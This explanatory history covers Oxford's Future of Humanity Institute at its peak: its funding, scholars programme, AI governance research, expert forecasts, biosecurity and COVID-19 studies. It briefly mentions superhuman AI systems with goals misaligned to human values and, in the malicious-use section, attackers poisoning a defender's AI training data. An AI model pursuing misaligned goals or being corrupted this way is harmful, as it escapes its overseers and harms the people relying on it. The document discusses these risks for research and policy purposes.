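# The Future of Humanity Institute at its largest, 2017 to 2020

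## The institute, the 2018 grant and the Research Scholars Programme

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that could cut them short. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but its researchers also came from mathematics, computer science, economics and the life sciences. It was small for its first decade, then grew to around 40 staff between 2017 and 2020, largely with money from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

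Much of FHI's work concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as through a catastrophe that left survivors with no prospect of recovery. Staff called their broadest line of research macrostrategy, the study of how present-day actions may affect long-term outcomes for humanity. FHI's page *Macrostrategy Research Group* listed the impact of future technologies and the assessment of existential risks under this heading. The two branches of its work on artificial intelligence were technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended, and AI governance, which is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced AI.

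### Origins and place in Oxford

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. As Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest donation in the university's history. Bostrom had heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and put his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

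*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest history, written by one of the first people Bostrom hired. Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, but it contains figures that appear nowhere else. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director. Their first major project, with EU funding, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and they took on some less relevant work to pay the bills.

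The Faculty had a considerable administrative role. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg for his post, and he recalls that having outside faculty members on appointment panels narrowed the choice of researchers, because candidates needed work that conventional academics would recognise. New hires had to fit Oxford's pay structure. Grant money went into an account within the Faculty, so even after the funder and the university had approved it, FHI could not spend it until the Faculty's administrators had done their part. These arrangements were a nuisance for a group of four people, but they became far more important once FHI's income depended on how fast it could hire.

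FHI's fortunes began to change with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an analysis of what might happen if machines became more intelligent than humans, and of why people might fail to control them. Bostrom had started writing a book about existential risks in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. The book was a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. FHI had already turned towards AI by then. It held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

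Sandberg, a former insider, dates a substantial rise in funding to the success of *Superintelligence*, and the main funder's reasoning supports his account. When Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its first large grant to FHI, the programme officer responsible, Nick Beckstead, described the book as FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of the risks of advanced AI to date. He considered the chance of increasing Bostrom's output a key potential benefit of the grant.

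### Following the money

The table shows Open Philanthropy's two main grants alongside the earlier income that Sandberg records. It is incomplete because FHI also received smaller grants.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | James Martin's founding grant and extensions | £1.3m |
| 2012 to 2014 | Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | £1.2m |
| 2012 to 2014 | Private donor, supplementing that programme | £225,000 |
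| 2013 to 2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m |
| Before 2016 | Other private donors | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, grants to FHI researchers | $1.8m |
| By 2017 | European Research Council | €2m |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy, over three years | up to £13.4m |

The first five rows come to about £4.4 million. Sandberg attributes roughly 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Oxford Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors, which evidently leaves out the two research grants. The school says in *The Future of Humanity Institute* that its direct funding ended in 2012, but in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) that its funding continued until 2015. The second Martin grant, which ran through a separate programme from 2012, probably accounts for most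 of the difference.

By early 2017 FHI was taking in and spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly. That March, Open Philanthropy gave it £1,620,452, intended to make its income less precarious. FHI planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With a year's costs in reserve, it could offer someone a job without waiting for a grant decision, or keep a researcher on between grants.

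Beckstead also had reservations. FHI's junior researchers got little attention from a senior figure like the head of a laboratory, and Bostrom gave them relatively little direction. Beckstead thought more guidance might help them choose better projects or carry them out better. A substantial share of FHI's most influential work was Bostrom's own, which already had funding, so doubling the budget might add much less than double the value. FHI also had limited experience of policy analysis and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology.

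Sixteen months later Open Philanthropy recommended a package eight times as large. The July 2018 awards totalled up to £13,428,434 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, and were for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy. The largest parts were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and for keeping and recruiting researchers in biosecurity and in the AI governance programme that Allan Dafoe had begun in 2017. In all of these areas, somebody other than Bostrom could direct junior people. The package seems to address the worries of 2017, although the grant page does not present it that way.

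The University of Oxford's announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, described a £6 million commitment up front, with further funds contingent on hiring, and called the donation the largest in the Faculty's history. FHI could therefore receive the full sum only by filling posts, which it could do only through the Faculty. If fully used, the awards would have brought in about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's total income in early 2017. Open Philanthropy eventually listed $12,250,810 as committed, between two thirds and three quarters of the maximum at the exchange rates of those years. FHI left a large part of the grant unspent.

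An earlier grant notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money alongside Open Philanthropy, gives a maximum of £13,328,434, exactly £100,000 less than the total on Open Philanthropy's page. The notice lists updates only to September 2019, while Open Philanthropy's page lists two more, in December 2020 and January 2021. The extra £100,000 most likely came with one of those, which would explain why Oxford announced £13.3 million and the grant database implies £13.4 million.

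Beckstead, who investigated both grants, had worked at FHI himself. His personal page, *About Me*, lists a research fellowship there before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, and Wiblin (2017) introduces him the same way in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. His co-authors on a 2014 FHI report on unprecedented technological risks included Bostrom and Cotton-Barratt, the leader of the training programme in the 2018 package. The page for the 2018 awards names Beckstead as investigator but does not mention the connection. This does not make his judgement wrong, and his list of reservations in 2017 was frank. But because the largest outside endorsement FHI received came from a former colleague, it is weaker independent evidence of FHI's quality than its size suggests.

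Open Philanthropy decided some of the later grants differently. It combined the judgements of a committee to set the amount of two grants, totalling £1,298,023, for hiring future research scholars.

### How the Research Scholars Programme worked

The Research Scholars Programme (RSP), a training programme, began in 2018. Sandberg traces it to frustration with recruitment. FHI's job advertisements drew many applicants, but staff often found them too attached to narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their research to anyone else's. Cotton-Barratt's answer was to hire people early in their careers and give them two years to explore.

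The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* describes the scheme as it stood around 2020, after two years of adjustment. Scholars were employees on two-year contracts, paid according to experience. The programme had two grades, one for people with little research experience and one for those with a doctorate or equivalent experience. It kept most of their time free for projects they chose themselves, which did not have to be research. A scholar could advise a government, write software or set up an institution, provided that thinking about long-term consequences had guided the choice. FHI still expected everyone to spend some time on research.

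Around this freedom the organisers built a light frame, most of it optional:

- Four times a year a scholar could join a project cycle, choosing one discrete piece of research and working on it for six weeks under a supervisor.
- A personal adviser met the scholar every fortnight to talk through plans and offer support.
- Every quarter the scholar reviewed progress with an advisory board, whose members the scholar picked.
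- In the second year came a major project of three to six months, which was supposed to end in something tangibly useful.

Applicants wrote a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words, with questions they were curious about, ideas for projects, and two proposals that set out their value, their method and the applicant's biggest worries about them. Longlisted applicants did a trial task, and interviews followed. Successful applicants did not have to carry out their proposals. FHI wanted to see how a person thought about what was worth doing. The programme's project manager picked out two faults in failed applications. Some applicants described the value of their ideas too narrowly, without reference to the long term, and some seemed overconfident and passed over likely obstacles.

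In the discussion below *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020), a post on the EA Forum, the project manager said that 9 of about 150 applicants started in the first intake and 10 of about 250 in the second, or 6 and 4 per cent. A few others turned down offers. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Two accounts suggest that some places went to people who were not well known in the movement. A member of the selection committee recalled that just under half of the successful applicants had been unknown to everyone on the committee. One scholar from the first intake, who had worked for an effective altruist organisation since 2016, knew none of the other eight even moderately well and had never heard of four of them.

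Nine people started in October 2018, but when the first two-year contracts ended in autumn 2020, FHI announced that ten scholars were leaving. The tenth was most likely someone from the second intake who left early. The programme expressly allowed scholars to take up another opportunity part-way through, but neither the announcement nor the project manager's post confirms that this happened. FHI also numbered its cohorts inconsistently. In 2020 it advertised about eight more posts, to start in spring 2021, as a "second cohort", while the project manager called the same group the third.

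Eight of the ten departing scholars let the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) publish their plans in *Next steps for departing research scholars*. Three had jobs at FHI: Cassidy Nelson as acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk in the AI safety team and Max Daniel as project manager of the scholars programme. Ondrej Bajgar had been offered a place on a DPhil (Oxford's name for a doctorate) and became an FHI affiliate. Carina Prunkl moved to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, Ashwin Acharya to a think tank on emerging technology, and Xavier Tierney to a master's degree in economics. Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run his own research institute. The programme was by then supplying staff to FHI and related organisations, but first destinations are little evidence of whether two years on salary had improved the scholars' judgement, which was the programme's stated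 purpose.

FHI's list of the scholars' work includes papers on AI risk, biosecurity and the control of COVID-19, summer schools they ran, and advice they gave to the Czech, British and Mexican governments. The organisers chose the items to illustrate different kinds of success. Many items had several authors from outside the programme (nineteen people wrote the best-known COVID-19 paper), so it is hard to say how much of the work would have happened without it.

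### What the scholars thought of it

The project manager's 2020 post also collects the scholars' opinions. About 11 of the 19 replied. The post was meant to interest new applicants, and the project manager dropped some questions and lightly edited the answers. The result probably favours the programme, so the complaints are more informative than the praise.

When asked what they liked most, several scholars said the freedom, which one called "near-total". Others valued the money and the university affiliation, which let them pursue whatever seemed most important, and the conversations at FHI, which gave them ideas for projects. One used the two years to become established in a new field and described the post as "the best career decision I could have made at the time."

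The complaints were about the same freedom. "Expect a fair amount of freedom, but little guidance or structure," one scholar advised. A scholar who had written a master's thesis in mathematics with hardly any supervision had expected to cope easily. This scholar explained that in mathematics a supervisor had supplied the theorem to aim at, peers had been available to compare notes, and a proof was either valid or not. At FHI any method from any discipline was open, and the scholar often could not tell whether a paper was good, whether progress was fast enough or whether to change course.

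Other scholars missed having senior people in their own subject. One of the few philosophers sometimes felt academically isolated, as did a colleague from another discipline. Another scholar gave fewer talks and attended fewer conferences than in a previous job, because little in the programme pushed scholars to deal with the world outside FHI. Another complaint was that too many talks, seminars and other sessions broke up the week, especially in the first year. One otherwise grateful scholar thought the programme had done much more for personal growth and "soft skills" than for career or altruistic impact.

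Some of this was a matter of fit. FHI warned applicants that people who wanted detailed management would do better elsewhere, and that those with a settled topic might be better off doing a PhD among specialists. But the replies also support what Beckstead had written in 2017, before the programme existed, about junior researchers without close senior guidance. Fortnightly meetings with an adviser and a board chosen by the scholar could help with planning, but they could not replace an expert in the scholar's field. FHI had too few such experts because its few senior researchers were spread over many subjects.

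### Students, summer fellows and the crowded office

The 2018 grant also paid for doctoral students. From the academic year 2019-20 FHI offered up to eight DPhil scholarships. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* describes them as providing full funding, office space at FHI and the chance to take part in the scholars programme. Candidates first had to win a place in an Oxford department, and FHI then invited applications from those the departments recommended. As a result, students from law, engineering, zoology and clinical medicine worked alongside the philosophers. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $939,263 for new DPhil positions.

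FHI also offered a summer fellowship for people at an earlier stage. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity with close ties to FHI, had run a similar scheme, which accepted 11 of about 90 applicants in 2019. FHI took it over in 2020, ran it remotely because of the pandemic, and accepted 27 of about 300. Fellows had six weeks and a mentor. They were expected to produce a research article or something similar, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship*. FHI did not open the scheme to applications in 2021.

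FHI needed more administration as its staff grew. In November 2018 it was advertising for a head of operations, who would be responsible for recruitment and fundraising, and told candidates of its "ambitious expansion plans". Its office space did not grow with its staff, and it remained in Littlegate House, a maze-like block in central Oxford that it shared with other small university centres. Sandberg counts around 40 staff at the peak, just before the pandemic, not including interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. Staff fitted desks wherever they could, and latecomers to research meetings had to stand. His history includes a floorplan from October 2019, labelled "the point of maximal density". It shows only the regular occupants, but on most days visitors were also working in the meeting rooms.

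## The Centre for the Governance of AI under Allan Dafoe

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, moved to Oxford in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which eventually became FHI's largest team. Lawfare's *Allan Dafoe* lists his earlier research topics as peace between liberal states, reputation and honour as motives for war, and statistical methods for establishing causes. Open Philanthropy had supported his work on the politics of AI while he was at Yale. According to Good Ventures, it then recommended another £323,646 for him to continue in Oxford.

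According to Sandberg, the reasoning behind the new programme was that even if researchers found a way to make AI safe, getting companies and governments to use it would be a separate set of problems. The programme would also fill the gap in policy analysis that Beckstead had pointed out.

In 2018 the programme became the Center (later Centre) for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, while remaining part of FHI. GovAI wrote in its annual report for that year that the new name signalled how much it had grown and its intention to grow further. It had five full-time researchers in 2018, seven in 2019 and nine in 2020, plus a looser network of affiliates and collaborators that reached 21 people by 2020. This growth was modest relative to the 2018 grant, and there was no shortage of candidates. When GovAI launched a summer fellowship in 2019, it received applications from more than 250 people and filled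 five places.

Publications grew faster than staff. GovAI counted two major reports and 15 academic publications in 2020, up from one and nine in 2019. However, its lists include some work done largely outside GovAI. One 2020 item, on how AI developers could make their claims checkable, had 59 authors, of whom three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates. OpenAI staff led the work. The 2018 list included Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which belongs to FHI's macrostrategy research.

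### A research agenda for a new field

Dafoe drafted a research agenda in July 2017 and released the first full version, *AI Governance*, in August 2018. He defined the governance problem as working out which global norms, policies and institutions would give the best chance that people develop and use advanced AI to good ends. As an example, he imagined a leading laboratory concluding, a year after he wrote, that a big push could bring superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. In this scenario, nobody could yet tell which abilities would come first or how to build them safely. Dafoe saw AI governance as preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

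He sorted the questions into three clusters and compared them to the problem of building a new city:

- **The technical landscape** covers what AI will be able to do, when, and how much it will cost to make it safe. For the city, this is the price and strength of steel.
- **AI politics** covers what firms, governments, researchers and the public want, and how their rivalry could leave all of them worse off. The city has developers, residents and businesses with competing plans.
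- **Ideal governance** asks what everyone would build if they could cooperate, which corresponds to the city's master plan.

Dafoe named four routes to catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow. AI could give a great power a reason to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until nobody could control it. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, especially if they are racing each other and skimp on safety. Even without any of these, competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value to avoid falling behind.

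Dafoe treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The harms would cross borders and generations, so no single firm or state has enough reason to prevent them. He concluded that the right institutions were plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. This conclusion is harder to accept for misaligned AI than for war or tyranny, because institutions can slow a race and pay for safety research but cannot ensure that the researchers find a method that works.

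The agenda left the problem of how to build safe systems to technical AI safety, and covered only what people working on governance would need to know about the solution, such as whether outsiders could verify that a system was safe. It also set aside small and moderate risks. Dafoe wrote for readers who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists, and noted that this did not mean extreme outcomes were likely. He declined to rank the questions. He advised researchers to look for ones that were important, tractable and neglected, but his simplest advice was to start on whichever question interested them most.

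Dafoe returned to the subject in *AI Governance* (2020), an essay on how research of this kind could do good. In GovAI's summary, the essay argued that the field should acquire "a diverse portfolio of expertise" because it was so uncertain about the technical and geopolitical nature of the problem. The pressing issue might turn out to be a contest between states, a monopoly or an accident, so a paper on any one of them could easily prove irrelevant. It would be more useful to have people who understood each subject and could advise when the time came.

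GovAI's work in 2020 ranged across antitrust law, corporate patents, women's suffrage and peace, and methods of tracing engineered pathogens. One of its researchers, Ben Garfinkel, also publicly criticised the classic arguments for AI risk. Deep uncertainty can justify almost any project, however, and gives little reason to drop one. A later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, still found a lack of clarity in the field about its research programmes. The places where GovAI's people went to work are better evidence for Dafoe's approach. By 2020 it had affiliates at OpenAI, DeepMind, GitHub and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Dafoe later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours.

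### Expert forecasts

The agenda cited a chance of about 10 per cent that AI would transform welfare, wealth or power within a decade, and about 25 per cent within two. These figures came from a survey that Dafoe had helped to run before he moved to Oxford. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey went to 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016. All had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 per cent) responded.

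To check whether the respondents were typical, the team compared them with a random sample of people who had not replied. The non-respondents had longer careers and more citations on average. But neither trait predicted a person's forecast, so the low response rate is probably a smaller problem than the wording of the questions.

The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most participants estimated when this would arrive. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the average of these curves gave a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. A smaller group estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Their average reached 50 per cent only after 122 years, in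 about 2138.

The 77-year gap makes little sense as a forecast. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could take over every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. The respondents evidently had no settled view from which to answer both questions. A smaller difference in wording also affected the forecasts, as people asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability gave earlier dates than people asked for the probability for a given year. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

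Grace and colleagues acknowledged that a long-term study had found experts worse at political forecasting than crude extrapolation. But they argued that technical progress has often been regular over long periods, and that an average of many forecasts tends to beat a single one. Dafoe was more cautious about his own survey, warning readers in a footnote to the agenda not to regard the forecasts as especially reliable, because the respondents were not experts in forecasting and nobody knew whether they were well calibrated.

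*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a follow-up survey in late 2019 that gave almost the same answer, a 50 per cent chance by 2060. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 gave earlier dates. Looking back on this work in 2024, Sandberg thought the main finding was how little the experts agreed, and he saw good reason to doubt both their individual forecasts and the averages.

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university-level mathematics competition, in about 2050, and to be routinely proving theorems fit for the top journals in about 2059. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Although the Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, the result makes 2050 look far too late. The research milestone is a stricter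 test, because the AI must also think up the theorems.

### Criminals, terrorists and governments

Some of the dangers under AI politics did not depend on machines reaching human level. In February 2017 FHI held a workshop in Oxford on how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented the results a year later. Seven of its 26 authors gave FHI as an affiliation, and others came from OpenAI, Cambridge and several think tanks. The paper covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers.

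*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would change security threats in three ways. Existing attacks would become more common because they would need less labour. In spear phishing, for instance, an attacker tailors each message to one victim, and software that did the tailoring would let the attacker target many more people. New kinds of attack would also become possible, such as imitating a person's voice, directing a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, or corrupting the data from which a defender's own AI system learns. Attacks in general would also become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. The report examined these changes in digital security, physical security and what it called political security, which included mass surveillance and targeted propaganda.

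The report made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
- Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and warn those affected when they can foresee harm.
- The field should borrow good practice, where it applies, from areas such as computer security that have longer experience of dual-use research.
- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

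"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also suggested studying alternatives to full openness, including risk assessments before publication and licences that give access to a system through a central provider. This was contentious because machine learning researchers commonly shared their results freely. Sandberg describes the dispute as being over whether openness lowers risk by allowing more people to contribute or raises it by spreading dangerous capabilities.

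Dafoe, one of the 26, later qualified the comparison with computer security. In a paper that GovAI lists among its work for 2019, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. A software company can usually patch a flaw once it learns of it, but there may be no such fix for a method of generating convincing propaganda. Their argument strengthens the case for caution about publication, but it also means the field could borrow less from computer security than the 2018 report suggested.

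### Measuring China against the United States

The agenda paid particular attention to competition between states. By 2018, many commentators believed that China was winning an AI arms race. Jeffrey Ding examined this belief and three others in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), for which he translated Chinese policy texts himself. He found that China had begun planning for AI before its national strategy of July 2017, that companies and local governments were pursuing their own interests, and that a real discussion of AI safety and ethics was emerging in China.

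Ding built an AI Potential Index to compare capabilities, which estimates a country's share of the world total on a scale from 0 to 100. He chose four drivers of AI development, found one or more measures for each, averaged the measures within each driver and then averaged the four drivers.

| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
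| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a major conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of companies; investment 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

The obvious objection to the index is that its equal weights are arbitrary. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese technology company Baidu, thought data mattered most, and data was the only driver on which China led. Ding answered that data would need more than four times the weight of each other driver before China drew level. But his figures imply a little over five times, because the United States leads by 76.1 points on the other three drivers combined and China leads by 14.5 on data. Errors in the investment figures also have a fairly small effect on the index. Ding quotes a rival estimate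 that gives China 33 per cent of world AI investment instead of 6.6 per cent, but using it would raise China's score only to about 19.

It is less clear that shares of inputs reveal much about capability. Ding called the index a first cut and admitted that it could not capture the quality of data or the best researchers. By 2026 the United States had an even larger lead in private investment, with $258.9 billion in a year against China's $12.4 billion. Yet Stanford University's annual survey of AI concluded that China had nearly erased the American lead overall, as Wilkins reported for the news site Futurism. Ding has since moved away from measuring who innovates most. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that a country's ability to spread AI through its economy deserves more attention, and that China is weak at this.

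### A pledge to share extreme profits

Most of GovAI's early work described problems, but the windfall clause, which fits under ideal governance, was an attempt at a solution. *Windfall Clause*, an entry on an effective altruism site, credits Bostrom with the original idea. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it into a contract. A company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if AI ever made them unprecedentedly large, which they put at roughly 1 per cent of the world's economic output or more in a single year. The commitment would cost the company almost nothing when it signed, because such profits were so unlikely. They argued partly on this basis that American company law, which requires directors to serve the company's interests, would allow it.

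Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate for each successive slice of profit. A company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the slice from there to 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the slice from 1 to 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. They applied it to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assumed that world output would be $268 trillion:

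| Slice of profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| **Total: $5,000 billion** | **9.8% on average** | **$488.12 billion** |

About 95 per cent of the payment comes from profits above 1 per cent of world output. A company that earned just that much would give away less than 1 per cent of its profits, which, according to the paper, is about what a typical large American company already donates. Apple, whose 2018 profits were 0.06 per cent of world output, would have paid nothing.

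O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a company with a real chance of such profits might sign, because the alternative could be heavy taxation or expropriation by an angry public. A signatory would also gain the goodwill of staff and customers immediately and pay only much later, if ever. But they conceded that the pledge becomes more expensive as the profits come into view. Elsewhere, to reassure companies that signing would not look like a boast, they pointed out that companies with a lower chance of a windfall should be more willing to sign. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme, because those companies are also less likely to owe anything.

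A related worry was that investors would prefer companies that had not signed. *The Windfall Clause* suggested that signatories could hand over shares instead of cash, and issue new investors shares with a prior claim on profits. It acknowledged that this might not be enough, and that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid perverse incentives.

### Press coverage and policy

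GovAI's work attracted much publicity. GovAI counted more than 50 outlets that covered the malicious use report and dozens that cited Ding's. Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, ranked the expert survey as the 16th most discussed article of 2017. But GovAI did not name a law or government policy that drew on any of these works in its annual reports for 2018 and 2019.

Officials asked for GovAI's views, or at least received them. Ding testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI in 2019, and Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. GovAI also sent recommendations to the European Commission on its AI strategy and led a joint submission to the US government on technical standards. None of this shows that anyone changed a decision as a result.

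Two cases from 2020 come closer to showing influence. When NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, began requiring each paper to include a statement on its wider impact, GovAI researchers helped write a guide for authors. The guide had over 14,000 views, more than the roughly 12,000 abstracts the conference received. It probably affected how some people wrote their statements, but NeurIPS had already made the rule. The windfall clause has a more direct claim to influence, though the evidence is GovAI's own account that it inspired the Partnership on AI, a body of technology companies and other organisations, to launch its Shared Prosperity Initiative. An initiative also falls well short of a company signing the pledge.

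## Research on biosecurity, AI safety and macrostrategy

The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* divided the institute's research into four areas. One of them, AI strategy, became GovAI. The other three (biorisk, AI safety and macrostrategy) had smaller teams, and people moved freely between them.

### Biosecurity and dangerous knowledge

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a zoologist by training, spent five years at FHI and helped develop its biosecurity programme. According to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, he went on to lead the funder's biosecurity work. Piers Millett had worked for more than a decade for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to SB7's *Piers Millett*. Snyder-Beattie, Millett, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson partly filled the gap in biotechnology that Beckstead had noticed in 2017.

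The group spent much of its time advising others. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Biosecurity Research Group* mentions a seat on the board of a gene-editing safety programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, and responsibility for safety and security at iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated that reducing the risk of human extinction could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks, even on assumptions that the institute called conservative. Their estimates were rough, and the result depends heavily on counting future people who would otherwise never exist.

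The team's *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) addressed what researchers should publish, a question GovAI also faced. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps somebody cause it. The paper argued that in biology such information was increasingly a greater security concern than physical materials. Rules that cover only listed organisms and kinds of experiment therefore miss some of the danger.

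Lewis and colleagues thought that openness and secrecy could both backfire, so the usual framing of a trade-off between openness, which speeds up science, and secrecy, which protects the public, was too simple. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocol, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and began developing them. In 2013, researchers who believed they had discovered a new toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they had found no antitoxin that worked against it. This made it harder for other laboratories to develop one. When some of those laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted that finding.

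The danger of a discovery also depends on who might misuse it. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, they probably know it already or could work it out, so sharing it adds little risk and may help defenders. Sharing is more dangerous when there are many unskilled adversaries, because it could remove the obstacle that was stopping them. Lewis and colleagues advised scientists to judge the hazard before starting the work, to compare how much the results would help well-meaning and malicious people, and to release them in the way that most disadvantages the malicious. They also recommended caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain. In the toxin case, however, caution delayed the tests that resolved the uncertainty.

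### Measuring what worked against COVID-19

Sandberg recalls that early in 2020 the biosecurity team noticed the new coronavirus and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. In *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*, Nelson and Lewis (2020) then urged the British government to prepare for accidental and deliberate releases of pathogens as well as another natural pandemic, because such releases could be even worse.

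FHI's best-known pandemic research came from outside this team. Jan Kulveit led the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which according to Sandberg supplied analysis to officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. According to Ough, it did not expand to cover the whole world because the university found it too difficult to accept a grant for that purpose. The project also kept a database of government measures against the virus, and Kulveit and his co-authors checked their own data against it in a larger study.

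In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (2020), Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues tried to separate the effects of measures that governments had mostly introduced together. Their data covered 41 countries, about four fifths of them in Europe, from 22 January to 30 May 2020. Two researchers independently recorded when each country introduced each measure and then resolved their disagreements. Countries acted in different orders and at different speeds, so for each pair of measures there were on average 504 country-days on which one was in force without the other.

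The statistical model worked backwards from reported cases and deaths to estimate daily infections, and from those the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. It assumed that every measure cuts *R* by a certain fraction, which can vary somewhat between countries:

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × …

Here *R*₀ is the reproduction number without any measures, and each *e* is the reduction from one measure in force. The table compares the results with those of a rival group. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues (2021) analysed the same data with their own model.

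| Measure | Reduction in *R*, Brauner and colleagues | 95% prediction interval | Reduction in new infections, Banholzer and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% | 17% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% | 24% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% | 32% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% | 5% |
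| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% | 18% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% | 23% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% | 12% |

The average *R*₀ was 3.3, and an epidemic shrinks once *R* falls below 1. Multiplying 3.3 by 0.58 for the strictest limit on gatherings, 0.62 for closing schools and universities, and 0.82 for closing high-risk businesses gives about 0.97. Brauner and colleagues concluded that some countries might have controlled the first wave without stay-at-home orders. The effect of these orders looks small partly because countries almost always imposed them when the other measures were already in force.

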